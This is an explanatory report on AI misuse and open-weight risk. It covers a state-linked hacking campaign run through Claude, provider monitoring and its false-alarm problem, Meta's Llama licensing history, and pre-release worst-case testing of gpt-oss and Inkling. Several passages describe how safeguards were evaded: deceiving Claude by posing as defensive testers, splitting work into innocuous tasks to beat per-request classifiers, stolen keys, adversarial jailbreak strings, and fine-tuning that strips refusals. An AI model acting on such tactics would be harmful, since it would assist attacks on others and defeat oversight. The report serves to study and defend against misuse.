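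Jen Easterly, a former head of the US government's cybersecurity agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks. But she wanted to know which tasks AI had sped up compared with standard software, and how often people had to intervene. Graham partly answered these questions in testimony a month later, though his figures came from Anthropic's own investigation.

Anthropic first announced that Claude had made thousands of requests per second. A day later, it corrected this to thousands of requests in all, "often multiple per second". The corrected rate is still too fast for a person, but the mistake exaggerated the speed that made the campaign seem new.

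The evidence linking the campaign to China is partly circumstantial. Graham said the group's hidden network and choice of targets pointed to the Chinese Communist Party, and that its operators kept Chinese office hours, took lunch breaks and observed national holidays. Hackers can fake a work schedule, and other countries share China's time zone, so the network and the targets are stronger evidence. Klein said he couldn't reveal all the evidence.

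Most of these doubts concern who was behind the campaign and how new it was, and they give little reason to think that Anthropic invented the campaign. Anthropic sells AI to security teams, so it may gain from a story about how powerful AI hackers have become, but it also had to admit that its product had helped a foreign government break into other governments' systems.

### How the campaign got past Anthropic's safeguards

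In 2020, OpenAI reviewed every application before launch. That isn't practical for a coding tool whose customers start new projects all the time. Providers now rely on several safeguards, most of which apply after a customer has signed up.

| Safeguard | Purpose | What happened in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Usage terms | Tell customers what they may not do and give the provider grounds to ban them | The group ignored them |
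| Identity and location checks | Keep out people from countries the provider doesn't serve and make it harder for banned customers to return | The group hid its location and used many accounts |
| The model's own refusals | Stop the model from helping with harmful requests | The group deceived Claude by posing as security professionals running a defensive test |
| Automated detection | Find signs of abuse with safety classifiers and with rules that match known patterns | An alarm made Anthropic's staff investigate |
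| Linking accounts | Find other accounts that the same people control | Staff spent ten days working out the extent of the operation |
| Bans | Cut off access | Anthropic banned accounts as it found them |
| Notice | Let victims, authorities and other companies protect themselves | Anthropic warned affected organisations and shared technical traces with other labs |

Anthropic therefore caught the campaign through automated detection, after its usage terms, its checks on new users and the model's training had all failed to stop it. Graham said Anthropic detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack. Anthropic then banned the group's accounts gradually over ten days, so some may have been active for more than three weeks.

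When Representative Seth Magaziner asked why detection had taken so long, Graham explained that the group had split its work into small tasks that each looked harmless. A safeguard that checks one request at a time misses this tactic, and the campaign became recognisable only when someone looked at many requests together.

Banning a Claude account also doesn't remove intruders who are already inside a company's network, and better detection wouldn't change that. Anthropic found evidence that GTG-1002 had given other teams its access to some victims' networks. Only the victim can remove the intruders, so warning victims is at least as important as banning accounts.

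After the campaign, Anthropic improved its classifiers for hacking and began work on systems to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

### Why most alarms are false

Magaziner suggested that a request for help finding vulnerabilities in one's own systems should raise "an instant flag". But abuse is rare, so even with a very accurate detector, most of the people flagged are honest.

Suppose that people have 100 million conversations with a model every day, and 1 in 100,000 is malicious. That makes 1,000 malicious conversations and 99,999,000 harmless ones. A detector catches 99 percent of the malicious conversations and wrongly flags 0.1 percent of the others:

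- true alarms: 1,000 × 0.99 = 990
- false alarms: 99,999,000 × 0.001 ≈ 100,000
- share of alarms that are real: 990 ÷ (990 + 100,000) ≈ 1 percent

If the provider banned everyone the detector flagged, it would cut off about a hundred honest customers for every abuser. Investigating each alarm for ten minutes instead would take about 2,100 investigators working eight-hour days.

Catching every malicious conversation would hardly change this, because it would add only ten true alarms a day. Reducing the false alarms helps far more. Suppose the provider runs a second check on the flagged conversations, which again catches 99 percent of the malicious ones but wrongly keeps 1 percent of the rest. That leaves about 980 true alarms and 1,000 false ones a day, so about half are real and a much smaller team can review them all.

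This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If one classifier wrongly flags a security professional's questions, another that reads the same words probably will too. A more useful second check would use information from outside the conversation, such as whether the customer works for a known security company or shares a payment card with five banned accounts. Assuming a catch rate of 99 percent is also optimistic when attackers make each conversation look innocent.

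The problem is much smaller when a provider knows exactly what it is looking for. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) lists 15,079 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children in the first half of 2026. About 84 percent came from comparing uploaded files with digital fingerprints of known abuse images. A provider can't check hacking requests against a similar list, because attackers and defenders send the same ones.

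### What providers' misuse reports have in common

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic regularly publish reports on the abuse they have found. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (October 2025) counts more than 40 networks that the company had disrupted and reported since February 2024. Their activities included scams, hacking, covert influence operations and attempts by authoritarian governments to control their populations.

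Many of the schemes are old. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) describes a fake dating agency, run from Cambodia, that tried to defraud young men in Indonesia. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* describes accounts that invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to promote an influencer's criticism of the United States. The people running the accounts also used ChatGPT for office work, such as formatting spreadsheets and polishing reports on their activities.

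In October 2025 OpenAI saw essentially nothing new in the harm, saying that abusers "bolt AI onto old playbooks to move faster". Google's later findings suggest that this view was incomplete. In November, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025) reported that attackers had begun to use malware that calls on AI to change its behavior while it runs. The next *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) was again mostly about productivity. But in May 2026 Google announced the first case of an attacker with a tool, probably developed with AI, for exploiting a software flaw that defenders didn't yet know about. The attacker had planned to use the tool widely, and Google thinks that its early discovery may have prevented this.

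Speed alone can also make an old method more harmful. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a group, apparently Russian state spies, that targeted more than 20 organisations, many of them in Ukraine. In the past, once security companies learned to recognise a group's malware, the group had to spend time and money replacing it. This group used AI to monitor whether security products recognised its tools and to rebuild any that were detected. None of the steps was new, but together they removed much of the advantage defenders gained from detecting the malware.

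The same report, published in September 2026, covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026. Anthropic concludes that GTG-1002's methods have spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. In one case, criminals who had broken into a software company used its systems to steal data belonging to about 200 of its customers, and AI agents did nearly all the work. After a year of similar cases, AI's contribution is harder to dismiss than it was in 2025, when Easterly reasonably questioned how much AI had contributed.

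None of this shows what percentage of abuse is new. Anthropic states that its cases are the most notable and novel ones and aren't typical, so researchers can't use them to calculate how common any kind of abuse is.

The counts of banned accounts cover far more people, but they are even harder to interpret. Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2025) gives 690,000 bans for the first half of 2025. Anthropic reported 1.45 million for the second half and 11.4 million for the first half of 2026. The eightfold increase in six months could come from more abuse, more customers, better detection or people opening accounts in bulk. The total also includes bans for using Claude from an unsupported country, so a ban doesn't necessarily indicate a crime.

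Some of the bans were mistakes. In the first half of 2026, 398,000 people appealed and Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans, or about one in nine. If the same share of all bans were mistaken, about 1.2 million people would have lost their accounts unfairly. The true number is probably between 42,000 and 1.2 million, because people who have done nothing wrong are more likely to appeal, but some of them will have switched to another chatbot instead.

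### Does monitoring work, or do we only see what it catches?

The 2025 campaign shows one important advantage of hosted access. Because every request went through Anthropic's computers, its staff could reconstruct what the hackers had done, close their accounts and warn organisations that might not have known about the break-ins.

The case is much weaker evidence of how often monitoring succeeds. A provider can't report abuse it never noticed, so nearly every published case is one the provider stopped. The reports would look much the same whether providers caught most serious abuse or very little of it.

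They seem to miss a good deal. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) reports that the company began investigating one Cambodian scam operation after a tip from WhatsApp, although the scammers were using ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) notes that some abusers switch between different companies' models, in which case each company sees only part of the operation.

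Criminals can also avoid identity checks by using someone else's account. In one of Anthropic's 2026 cases, an attacker stole an access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations. The account belonged to a real customer, so checking that customer's identity more carefully would not have stopped the attacker. Mitchell (2026), in *Google warns of AI-powered cyberattacks in live ops*, reports that Google has also seen attackers steal access to paid AI services.

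Anthropic found no malicious hacking on its Claude Fable and Mythos models, which have stricter safeguards. That is encouraging, but hackers who fooled the safeguards might also have gone undetected.

A better test would start with attacks reported by victims and check how many the provider had already flagged. If specialists who respond to break-ins identified 50 attacks in which hackers had used a particular model, and its provider had already flagged 20, the provider's catch rate would be about 40 percent, at least for attacks that victims notice. Google is well placed to run this test because Google Threat Intelligence Group draws on both break-ins investigated by its security firm Mandiant and people's use of its own model, Gemini. Providers could also pay security testers to stage attacks without telling the monitoring staff, and publish how many went undetected.

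Anthropic asked in its report why it should keep releasing models that people can misuse on this scale. It answered that the same abilities are crucial for defence, and that its investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the campaign. This is a good argument for giving Claude to defenders, but a less convincing one for selling the same abilities to everyone who signs up, since a provider could reserve the most dangerous ones for vetted customers.

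Monitoring also works only if attackers choose a model that somebody monitors. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, told CyberScoop she was astonished that GTG-1002 chose Claude, because a state-sponsored group could have built something private. She suspected that the hackers wanted Washington to see what they could do. Graham thought they probably chose Claude because it was good at coding and at working on its own. If he is right, Anthropic could stop them because the best tool for the job ran on its computers. Michael Coates, a security investor who testified at the same hearing, warned that American companies will lose this control as China develops equally capable models.

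## Meta's Llama models and the argument for open weights

Anthropic could shut down the 2025 hacking campaign because Claude runs on Anthropic's own computers. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, gave up that control when it published the weights of its Llama models. Its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, argued that open weights would make AI safer as well as cheaper. In 2026 Meta began withholding the weights of its best models.

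### From a leak to a public licence

Meta announced the first LLaMA in February 2023 and planned to give the weights only to researchers it approved case by case. About a week later someone leaked them online, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023). Vetting limits how many people have the weights, but any one of them can leak a copy. The paper expected such leaks to be frequent because a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and people can copy them without leaving a trace.

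Meta published the later versions deliberately.

| Model | Released | Who could have the weights | How it compared |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | February 2023 | Approved researchers, then anyone who found the leak | Behind the best closed models |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | Anyone who accepted the licence, including most businesses | Still behind |
| Llama 3 and 3.1 | April and July 2024 | Much the same | The largest matched or beat closed rivals on several tests |
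| Llama 4 | April 2025 | Much the same | A disappointment to many developers |

Fortune (2024) called Llama 2 the beginning of "a remarkable comeback" for Meta. The comeback stalled with Llama 4, when developers learned that the version Meta had entered in a popular chatbot ranking was different from the one it released.

### What the licence forbids

Llama 2 was free, but companies with more than 700 million monthly users needed Meta's permission to use it, and nobody was allowed to use its answers to train other language models. A separate policy banned uses such as fraud, weapons development and warfare. Because of such limits, the Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open-source software, said it was misleading for Meta to call the model open source.

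Meta can enforce a licence against an identifiable company, such as one with 700 million users. It has little hope of enforcing one against an anonymous fraudster, whose requests it never sees and who, as Seger and colleagues point out, won't care about breaching a licence. The terms therefore protected Meta's commercial interests much better than they prevented misuse.

Enforcement may be possible in some cases. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, suggest that developers could arrange some monitoring with the companies that host their models, though this would miss anyone who runs a copy at home.

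### Zuckerberg's case for openness

Zuckerberg made his case in a July 2024 open letter, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He compared Llama to Linux, the free operating system that overtook closed versions of Unix because so many people could adapt and improve it.

Zuckerberg stressed the independence that open weights give developers. A business that builds on a closed model must accept any changes its supplier makes to the price, the rules or the model. With the weights, it can fine-tune the model on private data without sending that data to anyone, and switch hosts if one charges too much. He also said that developers could run the largest Llama 3.1 model for about half the cost of a closed model such as OpenAI's GPT-4o.

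On safety, he argued that open models should have fewer accidents because many outsiders can examine them. He expected governments and large companies to have more computing power than small-time criminals, and said they could use AI to stop them from doing deliberate harm. He also argued that keeping weights secret wouldn't stop China, whose spies could steal them, and would leave a few companies with too much power.

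The argument about criminals resembles the one Altman made when OpenAI was founded, and both have the same weakness, which is that attack may be easier than defence. A big bank can outspend a thief, but a small hospital may not be able to. The hospital also has to repair every serious flaw in its systems, while the thief needs to find only one.

The argument about scrutiny is better, though it works less well for AI than for ordinary software. When a volunteer finds a bug in Linux, programmers can usually fix it completely and send the fix to users automatically. Seger and colleagues explain that a flaw in a model is harder to trace and that fixes are often partial. Users may also refuse safety updates, which often remove abilities they want to keep.

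Still, outside researchers found serious problems. They used Llama 2 and Vicuna, a chatbot built on LLaMA, to generate strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The same strings worked on the closed models GPT-4, Bard and Claude. Open weights had helped researchers find a weakness in the safeguards of both open and closed models, but had also given attackers a way to exploit it.

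### Why free models suited an advertising company

Zuckerberg wrote that Meta could give Llama away because its business didn't depend on selling access to models. Nearly all its revenue came from advertising. Its apps needed language models, so Meta stood to gain if models became cheaper. He also didn't want Meta to depend on a competitor's AI, having seen Apple restrict what Meta could offer on iPhones.

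If Meta spent $20 billion a year on running AI, and outside developers found ways to run Llama that cut the bill by 10 percent, giving the model away would save Meta $2 billion a year. Free models also put pressure on the prices OpenAI and Google charge, and this cost Meta almost nothing while it wasn't selling access to its own models.

A selfish motive doesn't make Zuckerberg's argument wrong, and many businesses did get a capable model for free. But the motive indicates when Meta might change its policy. Zuckerberg told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2024 that the economics would be trickier if the model itself became the product. He also said that Meta would stop releasing weights if a model's abilities made releasing them irresponsible.

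### Seger and Kapoor on the evidence

Seger and colleagues accepted that openness had done more good than harm so far, and that the models of 2023 probably couldn't cause the most extreme harm. They were concerned about models "likely to be developed in the near future" that might help people make biological weapons or attack critical infrastructure. They thought developers shouldn't publish the weights of such models, at least at first.

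Their two main reasons were that a developer can't take the weights back if something goes wrong and that users can remove the safeguards. Removing safeguards is also far cheaper than building a model, because an attacker who starts from the published weights avoids nearly all of the training cost. They estimated that training the largest Llama 2 model cost $1.7 million to $3.4 million, while running it cost at most 6 cents per 750-word request.

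Seger and colleagues also asked whether publication would help attackers or defenders more. The answer depends on what each side could have learned anyway, how well it can use the knowledge, how many people work on defences, and whether good fixes exist and spread quickly. They tentatively concluded that publishing highly capable models would favor attackers. They proposed access for vetted auditors, staged releases and rewards for reporting safety problems as safer ways to get some of the benefits of openness.

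Kapoor and 24 co-authors, one of them from Meta, argued that anyone who calls open weights dangerous should assess their marginal risk. They proposed a six-step framework for doing so and tried it on two kinds of misuse.

| Step | Finding flaws in software | Fake sexual images of real people |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the threat: who would do what, and with what resources? | Hackers, from individuals to states, automate the search for flaws | Individuals and online groups alter photos of people they know or of celebrities |
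| Existing risk without open models | Attackers already have automated tools | People already used Photoshop and face-swapping programs |
| Existing defences | Layered security, repairs and rewards for reporting flaws | Social media platforms can remove images |
| Evidence of marginal risk | No known case of successful malicious use | Clear harm to real victims, since fine-tuned models make such images much easier to create |
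| Ease of defending against the new risk | Defenders can use the same models | Difficult, because the models run on ordinary devices |
| Uncertainty and assumptions | Defenders keep better tools, and better models don't dramatically shift the balance | Models already released will remain in use |

They judged the marginal risk low for software flaws but considerable for fake sexual images. They also found that six of seven earlier studies of misuse had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. One of the six was by Seger and colleagues, which they assessed for its treatment of hacking. They stressed that an incomplete study isn't necessarily wrong, but it can't by itself show that open models increase the danger.

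The two papers agree on more than their reputations suggest. Neither team thought the language models of the time had made catastrophe likely, and neither wanted all weights kept secret. They differ mainly on what to do while evidence is lacking. Kapoor and colleagues want evidence of added harm, while Seger and colleagues worry that by the time there is any, the weights will already be on thousands of computers. Kapoor and colleagues admit that their framework can't deal with unforeseen dangers or weigh the benefits of a release against its risks.

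### The US government's advice in 2024

President Biden had asked the Commerce Department for advice on open weights. Its telecommunications agency, the NTIA, received 332 public comments and published its answer in July 2024. NTIA's *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) concluded that the evidence couldn't show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government not to restrict open weights for the time being, but to collect evidence, evaluate it against thresholds set in advance and be ready to act, if necessary by restricting access.

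The agency acknowledged that, under its plan, evidence strong enough to justify restrictions might appear only after a developer had released a dangerous model, which would be too late if the weights were open.

The NTIA also proposed that the government measure how long open models take to catch up with the best closed ones, which could help with this problem. If the gap is a year, officials have that long to watch how people use a closed model before anyone can download an equivalent, but a gap of a few weeks gives them almost no warning. The plan also depended on the government being willing to carry it out, and President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

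### Assumptions that newer models have overtaken

Kapoor and colleagues' reassuring assessment of software flaws has held up least well. They assumed that better models wouldn't dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. By late 2025 Claude was doing most of the hands-on work in a hacking campaign, and in 2026 defenders used it to find tens of thousands of serious flaws. Claude is a closed model, so these cases don't prove that open weights have made hacking worse. But what models could do in early 2024 is no longer good evidence that the risk is low.

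The same goes for biological weapons. Kapoor and colleagues cited two studies in which language models gave people little useful information beyond what they could find online. Those studies tested much weaker models, so a newer open-weight model needs its own test, ideally with its safeguards removed, as in OpenAI's later testing of gpt-oss.

Equipment costs have also become less of an obstacle. In early 2025 Llama 3.1 405B needed about $200,000 worth of specialised chips. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a model with twice as many parameters running on two Apple desktop computers. The model can do this partly because it uses only about 5 percent of its parameters for each word fragment.

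Seger and colleagues misjudged the timing in the other direction. In late 2023 they thought it prudent to assume the next generation of models might be capable of extreme harm. Llama 3.1 roughly matched the best closed models by the following summer, and nobody has traced a catastrophe to it. They also focused mostly on what a responsible developer should withhold, which matters less now that Chinese companies publish many of the strongest open-weight models. Their two main reasons for caution still hold, because nobody has found a way to recall published weights or to make safeguards reliably impossible to remove.

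### What people did with Llama

Meta said in March 2025 that people had downloaded Llama models a billion times. This shows that developers were interested, but one developer can download the same file many times, so individual projects are better evidence. Researchers in Switzerland fine-tuned Llama 2 on medical papers and guidelines to make Meditron, which outperformed comparable open models on medical exam questions, though this doesn't show that it helped any patients. They published its weights too, so hospitals could test it without sending patients' records to an AI company.

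The best-documented case of harm is propaganda. In September 2025 the security company Recorded Future reported that CopyCop, a pro-Russian network of fake news websites, was writing articles with versions of Llama 3 stripped of their safeguards. The network had previously used OpenAI's models. By running Llama itself, it avoided a provider that could have noticed and banned it. This is fairly strong evidence that open weights help people escape monitoring, but it doesn't show that the articles persuaded more readers.

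The military case is weaker. In a 2024 paper, Chinese researchers, some of them at an academy of the People's Liberation Army, described fine-tuning a small Llama 2 model to gather and analyse military intelligence. Meta said the researchers had broken its rules, but it could do little about it. The ban on military use didn't stop them from trying, but the paper doesn't show that the army ever used the result. The model was more than a year old and outdated when the press reported on the paper in November 2024, and China had comparable models of its own, so the marginal risk was probably small.

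Days after that report, Meta allowed American defence agencies and their contractors to use Llama. Its ban on military use had therefore mainly restricted those willing to obey it.

The small number of documented abuses is weak evidence that Llama did little harm. Such evidence is limited for any model, but especially for an open-weight one like Llama, because Meta can't monitor copies on other people's computers.

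### Meta closes its best models

The change began in July 2025, when Zuckerberg wrote that Meta would need to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*). Meta hired a new research team and began to favor proprietary models that it could charge for. By August 2026, Llama seemed to be "heading towards retirement", according to The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg’s 6500-word vision*.

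Meta released Llama's successor, Muse Spark, as a closed model in April 2026. It published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a much smaller model, in August and those of Muse Spark Open in October, but kept its strongest model, Muse Wonder, closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, Meta's AI chief, said the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology, for security and performance reasons, but wants to keep offering good open alternatives.

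Zuckerberg's arguments changed less than Meta's releases did. In an essay published with Muse Glimmer, he warned again that a few companies or governments might control superintelligence. He told Axios, in *Zuckerberg* (2026), that centralisation worried him more than any of the specific risks others were discussing. But Meta keeps its most powerful models closed, even though those are the models that most need sharing if centralisation is the greatest danger.

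Zuckerberg also defended distillation, on the principle that "you can learn from anything you can observe" (Chan, 2026, *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI*). Llama 2's licence had forbidden distilling Llama. Meta relaxed that rule in 2024, and by 2026 it was trying to catch up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so it had more to gain from distillation than to lose.

The new licence reflects Meta's new business of selling a paid API. According to *Meta releases 816B-parameter Muse Spark Open for coding and agent work* (Riley, 2026), most developers can use Muse Spark Open for free, but a company that sells it as a hosted service needs a separate agreement with Meta once its revenue passes $20 million in 12 months. Llama's limit of 700 million users affected only a few giant companies, while the new limit affects much smaller ones that compete with Meta's API. Meta also bans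 military and critical infrastructure uses, which will be as hard to enforce as before.

Meta says it gave Muse Spark Open extra safety training and that the model met its internal thresholds for release. But it published the weights before the full evaluation report, so outsiders could not check the evidence while Meta could still withhold the model. Publishing an older model while keeping the newest one closed gives some time to watch for misuse, much like the staged release Seger and colleagues recommended. Here the time was short because Muse Spark Open is based on a version Meta had launched only in August.

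### Can openness survive a change of business?

Meta's history suggests that a company that releases its models openly out of business interest will stop when that interest changes. Once Meta wanted to sell access to its models, giving away its best one would have meant competing with itself, as Zuckerberg had foreseen in 2024. Wang's security concerns may also be sincere, and nobody outside Meta can tell how much each reason influenced the decision.

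Meta still has commercial reasons to release models that are a step behind. Free models attract developers, and few American competitors offer anything as good. In *Meta shakes up the frontiers, open and closed*, Lambert (2026) calls Muse Spark Open the strongest American open model "by quite some margin", though still behind the best Chinese ones. Meta also has a political reason to continue, because Wang wants open AI development to remain centred in the United States.

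Developers who built on Llama can keep their copies, so Zuckerberg was right that no supplier could take the model away from them. But they still depended on Meta for a better model. When Meta launched Muse Spark 1.3 in September, it wouldn't say whether it would ever publish the weights (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*).

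## How gpt-oss and Inkling were tested before their weights were released

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. In 2026 Thinking Machines, an American AI company, published the weights of its Inkling models. Both companies assumed that somebody would remove the safeguards, so each made a version without them and tested it before the release. Both concluded that their models would add little to the danger from open-weight models that people could already download. These tests are a much better check than counting how often a chatbot refuses harmful requests, but they don't settle how much total danger is acceptable.

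### Why refusals prove little

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) report in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards. Enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make removing them laborious.

A lab also cannot recall a flawed model once people have downloaded its weights. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its closed model GPT-4o after outsiders found that it flattered users and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have withdrawn gpt-oss this way, because people were soon downloading it more than 3 million times a month.

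Developers of earlier open-weight models estimated the risk of misuse by reporting how often the models refused unsafe requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, OpenAI's study of gpt-oss, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) point out that these refusal rates describe only the released version, and a determined attacker would use an altered one.

### How OpenAI attacked its own model

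Wallace and colleagues took the role of a skilled team with good training tools and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. In this role, they further trained the larger of the two gpt-oss models with OpenAI's own methods.

OpenAI first trained gpt-oss to comply with unsafe requests. The model then refused almost none of them, and its general abilities didn't suffer. Next, OpenAI tried to make it as capable as possible in two dangerous fields. One version got extra training in biology and in searching the web, and another practised on 264 hacking challenges. OpenAI didn't release either version.

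They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three Chinese open-weight models: DeepSeek's R1-0528, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen 3 Thinking. OpenAI had already rated o3 below "High", the level at which its internal rules require strong safeguards. In biology, a model reaches this level if it gives novices meaningful extra help in creating a known biological threat.

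| Biology test | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with the open-weight models | Compared with human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long written answers about biological threats | Worse | About the same | Better |
| Errors in published laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than R1-0528 | Worse |
| Practical knowledge that specialists rarely write down | One point better | About the same as Kimi K2 | Worse than the experts' consensus |
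| Errors in unpublished laboratory procedures | Worse | Clearly better | Worse |

In the first row, the released model scored zero on the written questions because it refused to answer them, while the version altered to remove refusals beat the experts, who scored about 20 percent. OpenAI had to remove the refusals because testing only the released model would have missed this ability.

Small differences in the table mean little. For example, the table shows gpt-oss one point ahead of OpenAI's best closed model on practical knowledge, but *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) puts it 1.2 points behind. Wallace and colleagues tested a near-final version of gpt-oss, which may explain why the results differ.

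The hacking results were more reassuring. Extra training raised gpt-oss's score on professional-level challenges only slightly, and o3 still scored higher. No model completed an attack on any of five simulated computer networks without hints. The altered gpt-oss failed mostly because of general weaknesses, such as managing its time badly and giving up too early. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional ones. That many attempts might expose an attacker on a live network, but not one searching a copy of the software in private.

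These results were soon outdated. Within six weeks, Anthropic discovered the hacking campaign run through Claude Code. Claude was a different model, but the hackers had also built a more elaborate system around it than Wallace and colleagues had built around gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues list their fairly simple software among the reasons they might have underestimated what attackers could do.

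### Why OpenAI decided to publish

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives two reasons for considering the release acceptable. The company's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the High level in biology or hacking even after the extra training. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model scored close to the altered gpt-oss.

The first reason relies on a fixed limit and the second on marginal risk, the measure that Kapoor and colleagues promoted in 2024. Wallace and colleagues accepted that the release might add a small amount of new biological capability. They probably overstated this amount, because they didn't give the Chinese models the extra training or the same tools.

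OpenAI also asked METR and SecureBio, two organisations that test AI models, and the computer scientist Daniel Kang to review its methods, though they had no power to stop the release. The reviewers made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11, including nine of the 12 they had marked as very urgent. The review improved the study. For example, OpenAI added a test of laboratory errors whose answers weren't online.

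In *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel of the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels made this their main criticism, writing that OpenAI had compared gpt-oss with "a moving target" and had made the release decision without external oversight. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar ability without presenting comparable tests. People also made hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without its safeguards, as OpenAI had expected. Those versions don't show that the decision was wrong, because OpenAI had based it on what such a version could do.

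### How Thinking Machines judged Inkling

Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights* describes three kinds of tests on Inkling and a smaller model, Inkling-Small. The company's own staff tested the models' knowledge of weapons and hacking, and whether the models could use that knowledge. They also tested the models for ordinary misuse, including when the models acted as agents, and on harmful requests in 17 languages that combined text, images and sound.

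Four outside organisations had early access to Inkling. Scale AI looked for general misuse, and Handshake AI tested how the model treated vulnerable users, such as people with eating disorders. FAR.AI tried to draw out dangerous abilities in hacking and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Apollo Research looked for signs that the model might deceive people or sabotage their work.

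Finally, Thinking Machines trained versions of both models to comply with harmful requests and repeated the tests on weapons and hacking. These versions gave no new help and remained comparable to existing open-weight models. The company concluded that publishing the weights was unlikely to add material risk.

This conclusion is plausible, since neither model was among the most capable available, but Thinking Machines published less evidence than OpenAI did. It gave no scores and didn't name the models it used for comparison, so readers can't tell how close the results were. It trained its altered versions to comply, whereas OpenAI had also trained gpt-oss to be better at the dangerous tasks, and an attacker with money could do both.

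In some areas, the outside testers concluded only that Inkling's safeguards were not meaningfully weaker than those of other open-weight models. That finding matters for people who use the model as released, such as a teenager asking about self-harm, but it is much less relevant to attackers, who would remove the safeguards.

### From monitored access to open weights

Thinking Machines doesn't expect this reasoning to work for its future models, because as they approach the most capable in the world, the company will no longer be able to say that equally dangerous models are already online. It proposes to widen access to those models gradually, so that people can prepare defences before anyone can download the weights.

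| Who gets access | What they can do | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen defenders | Use the model through an API | Find and repair weaknesses early |
| Vetted defenders | Fine-tune it on the provider's computers | Build tools that detect and block attacks |
| Vetted safety researchers | Examine its inner workings | Learn how safeguards fail and what the model could do at worst |
| The public | Use it while the provider monitors | Show what kinds of misuse to expect |
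| Anyone | Download the weights | Run and change the model independently |

At each step the company would choose "the most open option the evidence supports", and it might never reach the last step. It could also withhold a model and publish it years later, if defences had improved enough.

The plan has an advantage over a single yes-or-no decision, because the provider can still withdraw access at every step but the last. But Thinking Machines offers one of those steps, hosted fine-tuning, as a service called Tinker, so it has a commercial reason to recommend that step and perhaps to go no further.

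Monitoring before the release can miss people planning serious attacks, who have good reason to wait for the weights and avoid being watched. A trial in which little misuse is detected is therefore better evidence about careless abusers than about patient ones. Thinking Machines also admits that it hasn't decided what evidence would justify each step, what would make it pause, or how to measure whether society is ready. Until these questions are answered, two companies could follow the same plan and reach opposite decisions about the same model.

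### Leaving dangerous knowledge out

If a model never learned how to do something dangerous, removing its refusals would achieve much less. Researchers mainly from the nonprofit research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute tested this idea in biology in *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025).

They filtered the text used for pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, in which a model learns from an enormous collection of documents. A program searched every document for terms linked to biological threats. The stricter version of the filter discarded every document containing at least two of these terms, which removed 8 to 9 percent of the collection. In the milder version, a small AI model checked some of the flagged documents and kept those that seemed harmless. This filtering used less than 1 percent of the computing power needed for training.

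The team then trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on filtered or unfiltered text. The filtered models knew much less about the dangerous topics, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities. To simulate an attack, the team fine-tuned the filtered models for 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of the kind of text it had removed. The models still resisted this attack, whereas attackers needed at most several hundred steps to undo earlier safeguards, which developers had added after pretraining.

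O'Brien and colleagues don't regard 10,000 training steps as a large obstacle in itself, because anyone who can run a hundred steps can run thousands. They think good training material would be harder to find. They used a harmless stand-in for dangerous material, which had cost other researchers more than $200,000 to make, together with its tests. That cost might stop an amateur, but not the wealthy attacker whom Wallace and colleagues imagined.

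Filtering also fails if the user supplies the missing knowledge: the filtered models answered questions well when the team put a relevant scientific passage in the request. An additional safeguard prevented this, but no combination of defences withstood both fine-tuning and a supplied passage. This may matter less than it seems, since someone who has already found the right passage may not need much help from the model. A model that could combine many passages and correct a user's mistakes would be more dangerous, but the small models in this study were too weak to test that.

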